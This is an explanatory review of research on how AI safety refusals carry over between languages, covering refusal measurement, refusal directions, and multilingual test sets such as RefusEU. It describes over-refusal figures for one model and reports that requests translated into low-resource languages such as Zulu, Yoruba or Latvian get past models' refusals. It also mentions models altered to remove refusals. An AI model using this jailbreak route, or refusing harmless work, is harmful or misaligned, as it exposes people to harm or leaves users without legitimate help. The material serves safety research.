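# Do safety refusals carry over between languages as concepts or as stock phrases?

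## What it means for a refusal to carry over between languages

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants also train them to refuse, which here means declining a request because an answer would cause harm. Most of that training is in English, but people use the models in hundreds of languages. The models also refuse in many of these languages, though much more often in some than in others.

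A model trained to refuse harmful requests in one language may also refuse them in another for either of two reasons. In concept transfer, the model has learned something about harm itself, so it refuses requests with the same harmful meaning whatever their wording. In template transfer, the model has learned a stock phrase, some variant of "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", which it repeats in English or in a fixed translation. One model can show both, because concept transfer concerns which requests it refuses and template transfer concerns how it words the refusal.

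### How models learn to refuse, mostly in English

A model is first pretrained to predict a vast body of text, much of it from the web. It learns its languages and most of its knowledge at this stage, but acquires very little tendency to refuse. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 before it had any safety training. They found that 77% of relevant answers were harmful in high-resource languages (those with plenty of training text) and 80% in low-resource languages (those with little).

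Refusals come from later stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with exemplary answers and adjust the network to make those answers more probable. The exemplary answer to a harmful request is a refusal. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to score answers in line with the preferences, then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization trains the assistant on the pairs directly, without a reward model. For example, in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built over 4,000 pairs in each of 12 European languages. The preferred answer is always a refusal, and the rejected one is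 a harmful answer from a model modified to remove its refusals.

Examples of this kind don't include the reason for the refusal. They pair a request with an answer, and a model could fit them by responding to the request's purpose or to an alarming word that tends to occur in harmful requests. If all the examples are in English, they do little to separate these possibilities, because the meaning and the English words always occur together.

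The examples are mostly in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) gives four reasons for the shortage of examples in other languages. Native speakers willing to do such sensitive work are expensive and slow to recruit. Red-teamers, the people who probe models for harmful output, rarely cover small languages at scale. Machine translation misses local context. Language models that could write or translate harmful examples in bulk often refuse.

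Safety research also leans toward English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024, though 28% of them were not about safety. English appeared about ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language, and half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, which the survey describes as a widening gap. The gap did widen in absolute numbers, but by the same counts the share of non-English and multilingual work stayed between 14% and 27% every year, with no clear trend. The survey is also a rough gauge because it covers only one family of conferences and only abstracts containing "safe" or "safety". Its figures on deployed models may be more informative. Of 24 top-ranked models with a published report,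 20 supported many languages, and the makers of 5 reported safety training and red-teaming in more than one language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a newer review of 50 studies, finds that the gap persists and lists uneven pretraining and too little native-language preference data among its causes.

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reported that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to under 1% of requests in English and 53% in Zulu; 79% of the requests got a harmful answer in at least one of four low-resource languages. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which used translations by native speakers, found a smaller gap in the same direction, with about 10% unsafe answers from GPT-4 in low-resource languages and 3.6% in high-resource ones. The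 two papers classify languages differently; Bengali, for example, is low-resource in Deng et al. and mid-resource in Yong et al. Shen and colleagues then measured harmful rates of 25% to 38% in individual low-resource languages and no more than 2% in any high-resource language. GPT-4 is long out of date, and some open models now reliably refuse translated harmful requests, while others still do not.

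### One request in three languages

Suppose a user asks in English, German or Yoruba for help with an email that pretends to be from a bank to get someone's password. Yoruba has about 46 million speakers but little presence online. The web corpus that *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi et al., 2026) uses as a reference contains 239 megabytes of Yoruba, a tenth of the amount of Swahili.

The best outcome is a refusal in the language of the request. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for the word or words that typically begin a refusal in each language. In German it was usually "Ich", and in Yoruba it was "Mo" for one model and "Mi" or "Emi" for another, all forms of "I".

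The model might also refuse in English. The German speaker then gets no help with the fraud, as intended, but gets the refusal in the wrong language. Something like this may happen with Llama 3.1 8B, whose typical opener for Yoruba requests was plain "I", the same as for English ones. This is weak evidence, since a Yoruba word can start with the same letter.

The model may also write the email. Wang and colleagues put 572 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B in each language and measured the compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. The rate was 1.9% in English, 3.5% in German and 82.9% in Yoruba. This definition of compliance makes the fourth outcome a problem.

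The fourth outcome is an irrelevant or broken answer. The model may keep repeating a phrase, or translate the request into English and stop there. Yong and colleagues saw GPT-4 mistake a request for a computer script for one about a theatre script. Azime and colleagues call this incidental non-assistance, because the user gets nothing harmful only because the model failed at the language. This is weak protection, since a model with better Yoruba could write a competent fraudulent email. Broken answers also make the results harder to interpret. Azime and colleagues scored the linguistic quality of Llama 3.1 8B's answers at 8 out of 100 across ten African languages, including Yoruba, against 74 in English. Wang and colleagues sorted answers only into refusals and compliance, so some of that 82.9% may well be unintelligible.

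### What sets off a refusal, and what the model writes

Asking whether refusals carry over as concepts or as stock phrases combines two questions. The first is what triggers the refusal. A model may refuse because of what the request means, or because of a surface trigger, a feature of the wording that sets off refusal whether or not the request is harmful. The second is what the model writes when it refuses. The refusal may be newly composed or a stock phrase, and it may or may not be in the user's language. Any answer to the first question is compatible with any answer to the second.

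| | Fresh wording, in the language of the request | Stock wording, often in English |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning sets off the refusal | The model refuses the fake bank email in every language it can read, however mildly the user puts it, and answers a question about how to spot such emails. The refusal mentions fraud, in German or in Yoruba. | The model refuses and answers exactly the same requests as in the cell to the left. Every refusal is the same sentence, whatever the harm. |
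| A surface trigger sets off the refusal | The model refuses when an alarming word appears. It turns away the question about spotting fake emails and lets through a fraudulent request in mild words. The refusal reads well in German or Yoruba. | The model makes the same mistakes about what to refuse, and every refusal is the same sentence. |

Models in the top row show concept transfer and those in the right-hand column show template transfer, so a model in the top right cell shows both. The wording of a refusal is therefore weak evidence about its cause. A model that reacts to single words could produce a fluent German refusal, and a model that interprets the request correctly could still produce a canned English one.

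The rows also differ in which languages they predict refusals will carry over to. German uses the English word "Phishing", and "Passwort" is close to "password". A trigger learned in English could therefore work in German even if the model does not understand the request, which makes German a weak test of concept transfer. The same trigger should mostly fail in Yoruba unless the user borrows the English word. But even success in an unrelated language would not be conclusive. Multilingual models tend to represent a word and its translation in similar ways, so a model could carry over a reaction to the word "bomb" into any language without weighing what the user wants to do. Distinguishing a reaction to a word from a judgment about the request requires matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests that are alike in wording, length and topic.

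One real model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, clearly belongs in the right-hand column, probably near the top. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested it in 12 European languages. It almost always refused with the same English sentence, and it gave harmful answers to no more than 2% of harmful requests. If it gives that reply to harmful requests in Latvian but helps with harmless ones, it is somehow telling them apart, even if it always words its refusals the same way.

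A model that refused everything would also score under 2%, so that condition needs checking. Neuwinger and colleagues provide a partial check by replacing the harmful phrase in each request with an innocent one and leaving the rest of the sentence alone. gpt-oss-20B refused 32% of these harmless versions in one test set and 45% in another, the most over-refusal (refusal of harmless requests) of the eight models they compared. These rates suggest that phrasing triggers some refusals, though they may be overestimates because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Still, the model did not refuse more than half of the harmless versions, so the rest of the sentence alone does not set off the refusal. The comparison can't show whether the model responds to the purpose of the request or just to the harmful phrase, because the swap removes the alarming words along with the harm.

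### Recognising, deciding, wording

Refusing can be divided into three steps. The model recognises that the request is harmful, decides to refuse, and words the refusal. Each step can fail separately. When a model writes the fake bank email in Yoruba, it may have missed the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and still not refused. These two failures look the same in the output but probably need different remedies. When a model refuses a German request in English, it has recognised the harm and decided to refuse, but has worded the refusal in the wrong language. A broken answer mostly falls outside this scheme, because the model never learned the language properly.

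Some evidence supports the division. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found separate representations of harmfulness and refusal inside the model, and they treat refusal as dependent on recognition. But the two steps may not be independent. Azime and colleagues fine-tuned a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya Earth, on requests and suitable answers without explicit labels for harm. Its score for sorting African-language requests into safe and unsafe still rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. Practice in responding seems to have improved recognition, or at least the model's ability to report it.

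To study the steps one at a time, researchers have to look inside the network. A model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called internal activations, for each token. The network's layers, often a few dozen, revise these lists in turn. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where requests that the model treats alike tend to lie near each other.

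A direction is a way of moving through that space. Researchers find a harm direction by averaging the activations for many harmful requests, doing the same for harmless ones, and taking the difference. A refusal direction is one that makes refusal more likely when added to the activations and less likely when removed. Studies do not always separate the two. Wang and colleagues first discard harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. They then compute differences in activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests in each language, at many layers, and choose the one whose removal reduces refusals most. Their refusal direction therefore mixes harm with refusal. This is fine for changing behaviour, but it makes the direction less helpful for distinguishing between recognising harm and deciding to refuse.

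A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test what information they contain. If a probe trained on English requests also worked on Yoruba ones, that would suggest the model represents harm similarly in both languages, whatever it goes on to write. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

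If all the harmless requests are about cooking, a probe can score very well just by picking up on topic. A serious test therefore needs hard negatives, harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, such as the question about how to spot a fake bank email. Even then, a probe only shows that the information is in the activations, and the model may not use it when it answers. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes too.

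## How refusals are identified in many languages

Any measure of refusals depends on how researchers distinguish them from other answers. A careful reader can do this for a few hundred answers in one language, but multilingual studies often produce many thousands, so researchers automate most of the work. The automatic methods make different mistakes in different languages, and some of the reported gaps between languages may be due entirely to these mistakes.

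### Lists of refusal phrases

The simplest method is to search the answers for phrases like "I can't help" or "I'm sorry", but it is error-prone even in English. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used such a list on answers to students defending computer networks in a competition. The list covered statements of inability, apologies, references to policy and warnings about misuse. Three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, and the list agreed with the majority label on 80% of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.60 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect).

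The list marked 50% of those answers as refusals, while the human majority marked 35%. Together these figures imply 35 false alarms and only 5 missed refusals. The misuse warnings probably caused many of the false alarms, since a helpful answer about malware can easily contain "could be used for". The list marked just 12.2% of all 2,390 answers as refusals, so the sample was not typical and the list's error rate across the full set may be quite different.

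A small error in a search pattern can also distort a comparison between groups. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, compared how often Llama 3.1 8B refused requests about North Koreans and about Americans. Their search pattern contained a straight apostrophe, but the model sometimes wrote "can't" with a curly one. The uncorrected pattern found 71 refusals instead of 91. All 20 missing refusals were about North Koreans, so the ratio between the two refusal rates fell from 1.76 to 1.15. Comparisons between languages are more exposed to this kind of error because nearly all the wording differs.

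Lists of refusal phrases go out of date too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found apologies in over 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in at most 4% of refusals by their models from early 2026. Anyone searching only for "I'm sorry" would wrongly conclude that the newer models had almost stopped refusing.

Identifying refusals with a list of English phrases can distort a comparison between languages. Suppose a model gets 100 harmful requests in each of three languages and refuses 90 in each. It usually refuses German requests in German, but mostly refuses Yoruba requests in English. A researcher who searches all the answers for "I'm sorry", "I can't" and "I cannot" would probably count far more refusals in Yoruba than in German, although the model refused equally often in both.

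| Language of the requests | Refusals worded in English | Refusals worded in the user's language | All refusals | Refusals the list finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | (same) | 90 | 90 |
| German | 30 | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Yoruba | 80 | 10 | 90 | 80 |

The list makes the model look far less safe in German than in English, although it refused exactly as often in both. The model also looks safer in Yoruba than in German, but only because it is worse at writing Yoruba. The list effectively measures how often the model writes its refusals in English. If the developers improved its language consistency (the share of answers in the language of the request), the model would appear to become less safe.

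The obvious repair is a separate list for each language. The refusal openers that Wang and colleagues collected are a step in this direction. They are the first words, or pieces of words, that were common after harmful requests and distinctive of them:

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | I, As | I, It | I | "I"; "As an AI" |
| German | Es, Ich | Ich | Ich | "I"; start of "I'm sorry" |
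| Chinese | 我 | 我, 很 | 我 | "I"; start of "very sorry" |
| Japanese | 申し, 私は | 申し訳, 私は | 私は | "I"; start of an apology |
| Korean | 죄 | 죄 | 저 | "I"; start of an apology |
| Russian | Я, И | Я, Из | Я | "I"; start of an apology |
| Thai | ขอ, ฉ | ฉัน | ฉ | "I"; start of an apology |
| Yoruba | Mo | Mi, Emi | I | "I" |

Wang and colleagues compared the probability of these openers with the probability of every other first word, which shows how inclined a model is to refuse before it has written anything. The openers would be less reliable for labelling finished answers. "Ich" begins a German refusal, but it also begins "Ich helfe gern" ("I'm happy to help"), so a search for openers would count too many refusals in German. The Korean syllable 죄 begins a word for "sorry" and would seldom open a helpful answer, so the Korean count would perhaps be about right.

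Longer phrases are more specific, but they miss refusals when grammar puts other words in the middle of the phrase. In German, a search for "Ich kann nicht helfen" ("I can't help") would miss "Ich kann Ihnen dabei nicht helfen" ("I can't help you with that"), because "Ihnen dabei" separates "kann" from "nicht". Lists for a dozen languages would need a native speaker and a validation sample for each.

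### Translating answers into English

Many researchers avoid this work by translating the answers and using an English classifier. Wang and colleagues translated requests and answers into English, then ran WildGuard, an open classifier that can label refusals. All their compliance rates, including the high ones for Yoruba, depend on this procedure.

This method's accuracy depends on the translation. Wang and colleagues tested their translations by translating the requests back into English and scoring how closely their meaning matched the originals. Dutch scored 91 out of 100 and Yoruba 72. This test covered only the requests. A weak model's answers in Yoruba are likely to be much harder to translate, and a translation program may turn a garbled answer into smooth English or a half-finished refusal into something else.

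*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) measured how much translation affects harm labels. A language model labeled answers as harmful or harmless in the original language, then labeled English translations of the same answers. The label changed for 28% of the answers in Igbo, 17% in Swahili, 17% in Lao and 5% in Haitian Creole. Among the Igbo answers, 31 changed from harmless to harmful and 14 from harmful to harmless. The model may have failed to detect harm in Igbo, or the translations may have made weak answers look more competent. Refusal labels might be more stable than harm labels, but the study did not test that.

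Even a perfect translation removes evidence about what carries over between languages. Suppose a German user asks for the fake bank email. One model replies "Es tut mir leid, dabei kann ich nicht helfen" and another replies "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". Translated into English, the two refusals are identical. This hides the language of the original refusal, which is half of what distinguishes template transfer from a newly worded reply. Translation may also hide the difference between a stock German sentence and a fresh one, because translation programs tend to reduce varied phrasings to the most common English equivalent.

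A program can easily record the language of the original answer before anyone translates it. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, four small open models answered 71% of Igbo and Swahili requests in English, compared with 22% for four commercial models. These figures cover all answers, not only refusals. A researcher working only from translations would miss this difference.

### Multilingual safety classifiers

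Some classifiers, often called guards, can classify text in many languages without translating it. One of them, Qwen3Guard, labels each answer for safety and, separately, for refusal. Training a model on harmless data is known to weaken its safeguards, and in *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) examined how far to trust a guard's measurements of this damage. They trained Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, and compared Qwen3Guard's labels with human judgments.

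For Korean answers from one training run, the guard measured a rise in unsafe answers of 14.1 percentage points. Three native Korean readers from outside the team, who did not know which model version wrote each answer, found rises of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points. The rise was therefore probably real, but the guard's figure was about 1.4 to 2.4 times as large as the readers' figures. One of the researchers had also read two batches of these answers and found that the number of unsafe answers rose from 1 to 5 in one and from 5 to 11 in the other, but neither increase was statistically significant.

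The guard seems to have reacted partly to a change in style. After the training, the share of Korean answers to harmless requests that it flagged also rose, by 5.5 points. If the new style caused that entire increase, the rise for harmful requests, averaged over three training runs, would shrink from 12.7 points to 7.2. But the harmless requests come from a test set written to look dangerous, so some of the flags on those answers may have been correct, and nobody read the answers to check.

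A guard that is more accurate in one language than another can create a gap between languages, just as a phrase list can. Nikkumbh and colleagues compared Qwen3Guard with their own labels for 30 answers per language. Agreement (kappa) was 0.87 in English, 0.80 in Chinese, 0.60 in Korean and 0.49 in Swahili. Nobody on the team reads Swahili, so they based those labels on translations. In Korean, Qwen3Guard matched 24 of the 30 labels, while the three other guards they tried matched only 18 to 22. With so few answers, Qwen3Guard's true accuracy in Korean could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

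### Language models and people as judges

A general-purpose language model can also label answers by following written instructions. This is more flexible than using a guard, because researchers can define new categories without training anything. Nawal and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer for harm on a five-point scale. In English, Chinese and Hindi, one native speaker per language also scored 400 answers. Their scores matched GPT-4o's exactly for 85% of the English answers, 81% of the Chinese and 78% of the Hindi.

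No native speakers were available to check the harm labels in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole, where mistakes are most likely, so Gemini 3.1 Pro was used as a second judge. It agreed with GPT-4o on whether an answer was harmful in 73% to 86% of cases, and labelled fewer answers harmful in all four languages. Absolute rates therefore depend on the judge. Comparing languages with a single judge is safer than relying on absolute rates, provided the judge is equally strict in each language. Agreement between two judges can't establish that, because both may be lenient in Igbo, for example.

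All these methods are judged against human readers, who also disagree with one another. In *Lost in Refusal*, two of the Korean readers gave the same label to 370 of 378 answers from the model Tiny Aya, but to only 71 of 150 from IBM's Granite 4.1. The first reader marked more than half of the Granite answers unsafe. Two later readers mostly agreed with the second, so the first was probably unusually strict. A study with only the first reader would have reported a very different rate of unsafe answers.

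People seem to agree more easily on whether an answer is a refusal than on whether it is harmful. Campbell and colleagues' three labellers reached a kappa of 0.80. In Li and colleagues' study, two authors agreed perfectly on which of 100 answers were refusals, after refining their rules in three pilot rounds. Neither study compared languages, and the coders had helped write the rules, so native readers recruited for a dozen languages would probably agree less.

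### When a harmless answer is not a refusal

Many studies label answers only as harmful or harmless, but a harmless answer is not always a refusal. When Tiny Aya was tested before any extra training, Qwen3Guard flagged 6.9% of its answers to harmful requests in English and 6.2% in Swahili, so by harm alone the model was about equally safe in the two languages. But the guard's separate refusal label applied to 71.1% of the English answers and only 50.9% of the Swahili ones. At least 22% of the answers in English and 43% in Swahili were neither flagged nor refusals.

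Some of these answers were presumably irrelevant or broken, and others too vague to be useful. In October 2026, Nawal and colleagues tried to separate such answers from refusals. They gave models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a page that would help carry it out. A model could refuse either when deciding whether to fetch the page or, after fetching it, when writing an answer. The study covered ten models and seven languages, and it varied the language of the request, the page and the answer separately.

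On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the other six languages. Four commercial models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all from 2025) fetched the page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. They fetched about 95% of pages for harmless requests in both languages, so they were not simply fetching more of everything in Igbo.

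The language of the page made little difference. Translating only the page lowered the average rate of harmful answers by 0.9 points in four small open models and by 3.1 points in the four commercial ones, and did not consistently raise it.

In another comparison, the request stayed in English, the page stayed in another language, and only the instruction about which language to answer in changed. When the commercial models had to write in Chinese or Hindi instead of English, harmful answers rose by 12.3 points. Across all four languages tested, 52% of the answers that became harmful had been refusals when the model had to write in English. A decision based only on the meaning of the request should not depend on the language of the reply, so this is some evidence against pure concept transfer in these models. But in Igbo and Swahili the average rise was only 1.4 points, well within the margin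 of error, and GPT-4.1 produced far fewer harmful answers in Swahili than in English. The comparison also leaves out requests for which the model fetched the page under only one of the two instructions.

Another language model then sorted the harmless answers into four groups. A refusal rejects the task, warns the user or offers something safe instead. A language deflection declines because of the language, for instance by saying the page is hard to read. A realization failure is vague or garbled, or misunderstands the request. The last group holds answers that looked harmful after all. When the small open models had to write in Hindi, 31% of their harmless answers were refusals, 26% were language deflections, 39% were realization failures and 5% looked harmful. In Igbo, only 9% were refusals and 70% were realization failures. In the commercial models, refusals made up at least 77% of the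 harmless answers in every language.

For translated requests, Nawal and colleagues estimated what share of all answers fell into each group. The table compares English with the average of Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Every figure is a percentage of the answers that followed a fetch.

| Models | Requests | Harmful | Refusal | Failure | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | English | 64.3 | 25.7 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
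| | Four lower-resource languages | 52.7 | 24.1 | 22.0 | 1.1 |
| Two larger open models | English | 56.0 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| | Four lower-resource languages | 62.8 | 24.6 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Four commercial models | English | 46.5 | 47.9 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| | Four lower-resource languages | 60.7 | 32.4 | 5.1 | 1.9 |

In the small models (Qwen2.5 3B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B), harmful answers fell by almost 12 points outside English. This drop does not show better safety, because refusals stayed near 25% while failures rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. The models often failed to identify what the user wanted. When Nawal and colleagues asked only for an English summary of each request, the models' summaries captured the goal of 99% of English requests and 32% of those in the four other languages.

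The request-by-request results fit this explanation. With requests to reproduce copyrighted text excluded, the harm rate was about the same in English (67.9%) and the other languages (71.0%) on requests that the small models had understood. On requests that they had not understood, it fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the other languages.

The steady 25% is a little misleading because it counts only refusals made after a model fetched the page. The small models fetched the page for 61.7% of harmful requests in English and 92.1% in the four other languages. Based on a rough multiplication of the averages, the share of requests that a model either did not fetch for or refused after fetching falls from about 54% in English to about 30% in the other languages. But in Lao and Haitian Creole, where Nawal and colleagues checked, only 66% and 54% of the small models' replies without a fetch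 were refusals, and most of the others showed trouble with the language. Still, these models probably refused much less often in the other languages than in English, which the table does not show.

No person has checked how the answers were sorted into groups, and refusal is hard to distinguish from failure. A vague answer may mean that the model can do no better or that it is deliberately withholding detail. When the small models had to write in Igbo or Swahili, 79% of their harmless answers counted as deflections or failures. Excluding the vague answers lowers the share to 62.5%, which is still a majority. The conclusion therefore holds for these models, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

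### The parts of a refusal

Genuine refusals take many forms, some of which matter for what carries over between languages. Li and colleagues gave 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and described the answers using a three-layer scheme from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context.

The outermost layer is whether the answer complies fully, partly or not at all. Coders judge this by what the model delivers, so a model that says "I can't help with that" and then writes the fake bank email has complied. Kashif and colleagues saw milder versions of this, in which answers open with a disclaimer about being an AI and then continue as normal. They recommend a separate category for such answers, since a phrase list may count them as refusals.

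The next layer of the scheme classifies the reason given for refusing. In 70% of refusals, the models said that the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. Another 23% gave no reason, 6% appealed to the model's own rules, and 1% claimed inability. Language deflection would presumably count as a claim of inability, but it fits poorly there because the scheme treats such claims as justifications for refusing, whereas deflection in a multilingual study may be a sign that the model could not do the task.

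Refusals can be explicit or implicit. An explicit refusal directly negates the action, as in "I won't write this". An implicit one leaves the user to infer the refusal, for example from an expression of discomfort or a change of subject. About 90% of refusals were explicit and 10% implicit, so even a complete list of explicit phrases would miss about one in ten. Models offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals, and in 39% they provided safer help, such as advice on spotting fake bank emails. An automatic judge could easily misclassify these answers as compliance because they are long, helpful and on topic.

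The scheme also records when a model refers to its own role or nature, as in "As an AI, I can't...". Such phrases are useful for tracing whether stock wording carries over between languages, because they may appear in German or Yoruba as word-for-word translations that a native speaker would find odd. Li and colleagues did not compare languages, though. A reference to being an AI does not prove that a refusal is a stock phrase, since the model can still explain exactly what is wrong with the request.

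GPT-5.5 applied the scheme to all 3,200 answers. On the 100 that people had also coded, it agreed with them on 95% of decisions and 94% of reasons. Agreement was lower on finer distinctions, such as whether the model had provided safer help (83%). GPT-5.5 also refused to label 0.5% of the answers, a small problem that could grow if judges refuse more often in some languages than in others.

### Coding decision, language, wording and reason

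A single label for refusal discards most of the information these methods can provide. To compare concept transfer with template transfer, coders need to record at least the decision, the language of the answer, whether the wording is stock or fresh, and whether the stated reason fits the request. The table applies these four labels to invented answers to the German request for a fake bank email, all shown in English regardless of their original language.

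| Answer | Decision | Language | Wording | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I won't help you trick bank customers out of their passwords." | Refusal | German | Fresh | Fits |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | Refusal | German | Stock | None |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | Refusal | English | Stock | None |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't give medical advice." | Refusal | German | Stock | Does not fit |
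| "I can't read German well enough to answer." | Language deflection | English | Not coded | Not coded |
| "Phishing is illegal. Here is the email..." | Harmful answer after a disclaimer | German | Not coded | Not coded |
| The word "bank", forty times | Failure | German | Not coded | Not coded |

Coders need categories for deflection, failure, partial or disclaimed compliance, and answers too vague to classify. Without the last category, they have to guess whether a vague answer was deliberate. Native readers should classify a sample of answers in every language, and the researchers should report the judge's accuracy for each language separately. A program can identify each answer's language from the original text, but answers that mix languages need their own label.

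To identify stock wording, a coder has to compare the same model's refusals of many different requests and look for sentences that recur regardless of the harm, since a single answer can't show this. The comparison should use the original text, with translations only as an aid for matching a German stock phrase to its English counterpart. A German sentence that recurs across refusals counts as stock even if it is idiomatic.

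The reason column is the most informative and the easiest to misjudge, because a coder who has just read the request may see a connection to it in almost any warning. A stricter method is to show the coder a refusal with several harmful requests and ask which one it answers. If coders can match a Yoruba refusal to the bank email, the model has identified something about that request, though perhaps only its topic. When a refusal gives no reason, the column is empty, which is a serious limitation for older models. According to Li and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave no reason in 77% of its refusals.

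## What released models do when asked in other languages

Two test sets from 2026 show how openly released models respond to harmful requests in many languages. RefusEU has separately written requests in 12 European languages and includes a record of which language the models answered in. MSafeTemp has versions of the same requests in up to 60 languages, along with harmless counterparts.

### RefusEU and its survey of open models

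Krasnodębska and colleagues had a language model write harmful requests directly in English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Each request belongs to one of 14 harm categories, such as fraud or hate, and many also have a distinctive style, such as slang, role play or a false claim of authority. The researchers kept only requests that two safety classifiers both labelled unsafe. The test set has 1,400 requests per language, 100 in each category.

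The same two classifiers then labelled the models' answers, and GPT-4o-mini decided when they disagreed. The table gives the attack success rate (here, the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer) for seven open models from 2024 and 2025 in seven of the languages.

| Model | English | German | Spanish | Polish | Czech | Slovenian | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
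| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.1 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.4 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 14.8 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.7 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 23.4 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 13.2 | 21.1 | 29.5 | 34.6 |
| Mistral Nemo | 37.6 | 11.4 | 35.7 | 35.6 | 36.4 | 42.5 | 31.7 |

The smaller Llama and Qwen models have much larger gaps between languages than the larger ones. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the safest models in English and the most harmful of the seven in Latvian. Mistral Nemo often gave harmful answers even in English, so it had little refusal behavior to carry over to other languages. Individual figures in the table may be quite inaccurate, though. Krasnodębska and colleagues also report a rate of 2.3% for Llama 3.1 8B in Polish, where the table has 13.2%, although their two figures for Latvian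 are identical.

Five of the seven models had their lowest rate in German, lower even than in English. This is more likely due to differences in the requests, which are not translations of one another, than to the models being safest in German. Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 8B modified to remove its refusals. It gave harmful answers to 75% of the English requests but only 26% of the German ones, so many of the German requests seem unlikely to draw a harmful answer from any model. In one German example, a self-described police colonel demands to know how the model gave someone false financial advice, and the dataset's supposedly harmful answer is a polite letter written by a modified version of the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

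The dataset's quality checks would not have caught this. NASK, the Polish research institute behind RefusEU, says a manual audit confirmed 100% accuracy, but that figure refers to the refusals the dataset supplies as model answers. The reviewer, who worked from machine translations, also found nearly all the requests dangerous, but judged only 57 of 100 sample harmful answers in German to be actually dangerous, compared with 93 in English.

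In Latvian, the modified Llama 8B gave harmful answers to 54% of requests, and the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B to 35%. If the two models are otherwise alike, refusals prevented only about a third of the harmful answers in Latvian, compared with about 99% in English. This rough correction makes the gap between the two languages even larger than it is in the raw rates.

### Which language the models answer in

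gpt-oss-20B's habit of refusing with one English sentence was weaker in some languages than in others. The table gives the percentage of all its answers that were in the language of the request. The rest need not all be in English, although most probably were.

| Language of the request | Answers in that language | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| German | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Spanish | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Italian | 4.8 | 1.3 |
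| French | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Slovenian | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| Portuguese | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| Lithuanian | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| Latvian | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| Slovak | 15.0 | 1.5 |
| Polish | 15.3 | 0.1 |
| Czech | 23.6 | 1.5 |

The English sentence looks more like a habit than a fallback for languages gpt-oss can't write. The model presumably writes German better than Slovak, but it answered in German far less often. About 15% of its answers to Polish requests were in Polish and harmless. Most of these were probably refusals, so the model seems able to refuse in Polish but seldom does.

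The two Llama models answered in the language of the request at least 98% of the time in every language. The Qwen models mostly did too, but one fell to 79% in Polish and 85% in Slovak. One Mistral model fell to 78% in Latvian and the other to 60% in Slovenian. Krasnodębska and colleagues note that the Mistral models sometimes answered in English. Some of the answers not counted as Slovenian could have been in a close relative such as Croatian, or the language detector may have confused the two. These figures cover all answers, including harmful ones, so they do not show which language the Mistral models refused in.

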